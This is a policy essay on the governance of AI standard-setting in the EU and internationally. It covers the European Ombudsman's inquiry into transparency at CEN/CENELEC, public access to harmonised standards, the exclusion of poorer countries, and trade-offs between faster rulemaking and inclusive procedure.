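Anjinho opened the European Ombudsman's inquiry that September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, containing 13 questions for the Commission. The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found that position difficult to reconcile with recent court rulings.

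The Commission replied in February 2026 and accepted that it had to monitor the work in detail. Seven of its officials observe the committee without a vote, and in February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. But it did not hold a list of the experts' employers, and the platform its officials use shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission also rejected the suggestion that the committee should follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to banning such conflicts, but not to disclosing them.

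Anjinho accepted much of the reply. The remaining issue was whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies. The European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, requests a meeting to discuss it.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November 2026, which the Ombudsman announced two days later. Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

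This outcome is better for the Commission than for the committee. An ombudsman judges whether an institution has behaved properly, which is a narrower question than whether the right people are writing the rules. The ombudsman's suggestions are also not binding. The inquiry took more than 16 months from complaint to decision, and the first AI standard, EN 18286, was adopted and took legal effect before the inquiry ended.

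### Free access to standards

The first of the court rulings behind the inquiry was *James Elliott Construction* (2016). In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

This made it harder to justify charging people to read the standards. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four of them, three about toys. The Commission refused, mainly to protect copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law.

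The European Commission interprets the ruling as covering only standards that it has cited in the Official Journal. On that view, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 in October 2026 but has no right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission also believes it must refuse access to preparatory documents to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Anjinho noted in April that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to such documents.

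The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, says that all current projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body. The public can therefore read a draft at the enquiry stage and the final text once it is law, but cannot find out why the committee chose one option over another.

Publishing minutes and affiliations would hardly slow the committee down, since the minutes and membership list already exist and the committee could collect experts' employers by adding one question to the registration form. Secrecy protects the participants and the standards bodies' sales income rather than speed, so in this case a body could become more legitimate without becoming slower.

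### Poorer countries

Slow international bodies have a better record of including poorer countries than most of the alternatives, but the inclusion is mainly formal. About 100 of ISO's roughly 170 national members neither take part in nor observe its joint committee on AI. Many of them can still vote at the enquiry stage, but by then the committee has already made most of the important choices.

Smaller groups exclude far more countries. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body on AI examined seven prominent international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the first AI safety summits. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, while 118, most of them in the global South, had taken part in none.

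A vote is also of limited use to a government that has nobody to read the draft, which is a common problem at ICAO. Such a government loses little from a shorter consultation, and might gain more from one expert paid for by somebody else than from another six months to comment.

### The three remedies compared

The table shows how much time each remedy saves and whom it excludes. The saving for annexes is a rough estimate based on the hypothetical timetable for replacing a hacking test. The saving for national and specialist bodies is also a rough estimate, based on comparing the EU's code of practice with EN 18286.

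| | Goal-based standards | Technical annexes | National regulators and specialist bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Little at adoption, but an assessor can ask for new evidence at the next release | Nearly two years per amendment | About two and a half years |
| Who loses a say | Governments and the public, on how safe is safe enough | States that lose the vote, and parliaments that would have ratified the change | Countries without testers, and anyone the body chooses not to consult |
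| Who can object afterwards | Other authorities, if the agreement lets them refuse an approval | Any party during the objection period, though one objection may not be enough | National courts and legislatures, and foreign regulators that refuse recognition |
| If the rule is wrong | Poor judgements can go unnoticed for years, as with New Zealand's leaky buildings | Every party applies the same mistake until the next amendment | Recognition can spread the mistake, but any country can act alone within days, as with the 737 MAX |

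States lose control most obviously through technical annexes, because an annex can bind a state to a text it opposed. But the state knows this when it joins, the main agreement can limit what the annex may contain, and every later change goes to a recorded vote. The loss is therefore easy to see and negotiate over.

With goal-based standards, every state agrees to the text, so no state appears to lose. But an assessor in one country may then accept a level of risk that another country's government would never have accepted in the negotiations. Because the safety case is confidential, that government may not learn of the decision.

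Relying on national bodies is the fastest remedy, but it is the hardest on people outside the country that does the testing. They may use the same model, but they can't vote out that country's government or go to court there, as its own people can. Recognizing its tests would be fairer to them if the country had to include tests that others asked for, such as tests in their own languages.

### What delay costs

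The alternative to a rushed rule may be several years with no rule, although people who defend slow procedures often compare the rushed rule with a careful one. During those years, companies decide for themselves what to test, which risks to accept and when to release a model. Their practices in effect become the rules, and nobody outside the companies has had a say in them.

Committees may then turn that practice into the official text. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard setting on behalf of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape everything that follows. The longer the committee takes, the more developed those policies become and the more expensive they are to change.

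Long procedures also wear out the participants with the least money. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission listed the length of the process and the cost of taking part among the main difficulties for consumer, labour and environmental groups. An expert who can spare five hours a week would give about 1,000 hours to a four-year project but only about 200 to a nine-month one, so a charity might well complete the shorter project but drop out of the longer one.

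The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules shows how delay can hurt the public. Elected politicians approved the postponement, so it was formally legitimate, but a private committee's timetable had narrowed their choices. Job applicants assessed by hiring software must wait longer for the new protections, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

Speed alone would not reduce the influence of companies. A body with only six weeks to produce a text is even more likely to start from whatever draft a company has ready. Their influence depends a lot on who pays for the first draft. NIST's zero drafts and the EU's code of practice are both attempts to have a public authority or independent experts write that draft, and both took months rather than years.

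### Safeguards

Several safeguards might let a body act quickly without excluding people for good, and governments have tried versions of most of them.

Paying people to participate takes the least time. The EU gives annual grants averaging €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million. These sums cover standards on every subject, including AI. ANEC has experts in all of the AI committee's working groups and ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, so the money has had some effect, though it has not given either organisation a vote.

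SMEunited, an association representing small firms, objects that the Commission's reform risks limiting their role to standards that support EU legislation (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

In 2003 the UN's food and health agencies set up a trust fund that paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend meetings of Codex Alimentarius, the body that writes international food standards. Its successor, launched in 2016, mainly helps countries build the expertise to prepare their own positions. A fund for AI standards could similarly pay for analysts in delegates' home countries as well as flights to Geneva.

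Publishing reasons also takes little time, since a regulator that skips a consultation can explain why in a few pages. The Commission's record is discouraging, though. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* describes three complaints about proposals on corporate sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling that the Commission had treated as urgent. The Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had not properly explained or documented why it bypassed its normal steps. A duty to give reasons works better if someone can suspend a rule issued without them.

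Kommerskollegium wants similar protection for common specifications, which the Commission can use in place of late standards. It recommends limiting them to well-defined exceptional cases and setting clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy during their preparation.

Later ratification lets a rule apply at once and puts it through the full procedure afterwards. For example, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, can issue an emergency standard without prior public comment but must complete the ordinary procedure within six months. In 2021 it used this power to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022, holding that OSHA had probably exceeded its authority. An emergency power over AI would be safer from such challenges if the agreement creating it listed the hazards it covered.

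Expiry dates have a mixed record. ISO requires a committee to convert or withdraw a Publicly Available Specification within six years, which is far too long for a test of AI models. ICAO's temporary ban on lithium-ion battery cargo had no expiry date and was to end once a packaging standard was finished. That standard proved hard to finish, and the 2025–2026 edition of ICAO's instructions still contained the ban.

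A fixed expiry date also lets opponents of an emergency restriction wait for it to lapse. If renewal takes a two-thirds vote, just over a third of the members can end the restriction by doing nothing, even if the hazard remains. One solution is to let a simple majority renew the restriction once, for six months, and require the full procedure after that.

Appeals give an excluded group a chance to be heard, but they have been slow. The Ombudsman's inquiry took 16 months, and the case about toy standards took more than five years from the request to the final ruling. Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a harmonised standard after the Commission has cited it. The Commission, which approved the standard, then makes the final decision on whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

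An appeal panel for AI rules would need a deadline of perhaps 30 days and a rule on whether a restriction applies during the appeal. For severe hazards, it probably should. A developer that wins its appeal could then release its model a month late, which would put it at a disadvantage when rivals release one every two months. But if the panel suspended the restriction and then upheld it, the developer might already have published the model's weights, and nobody could recall the copies.
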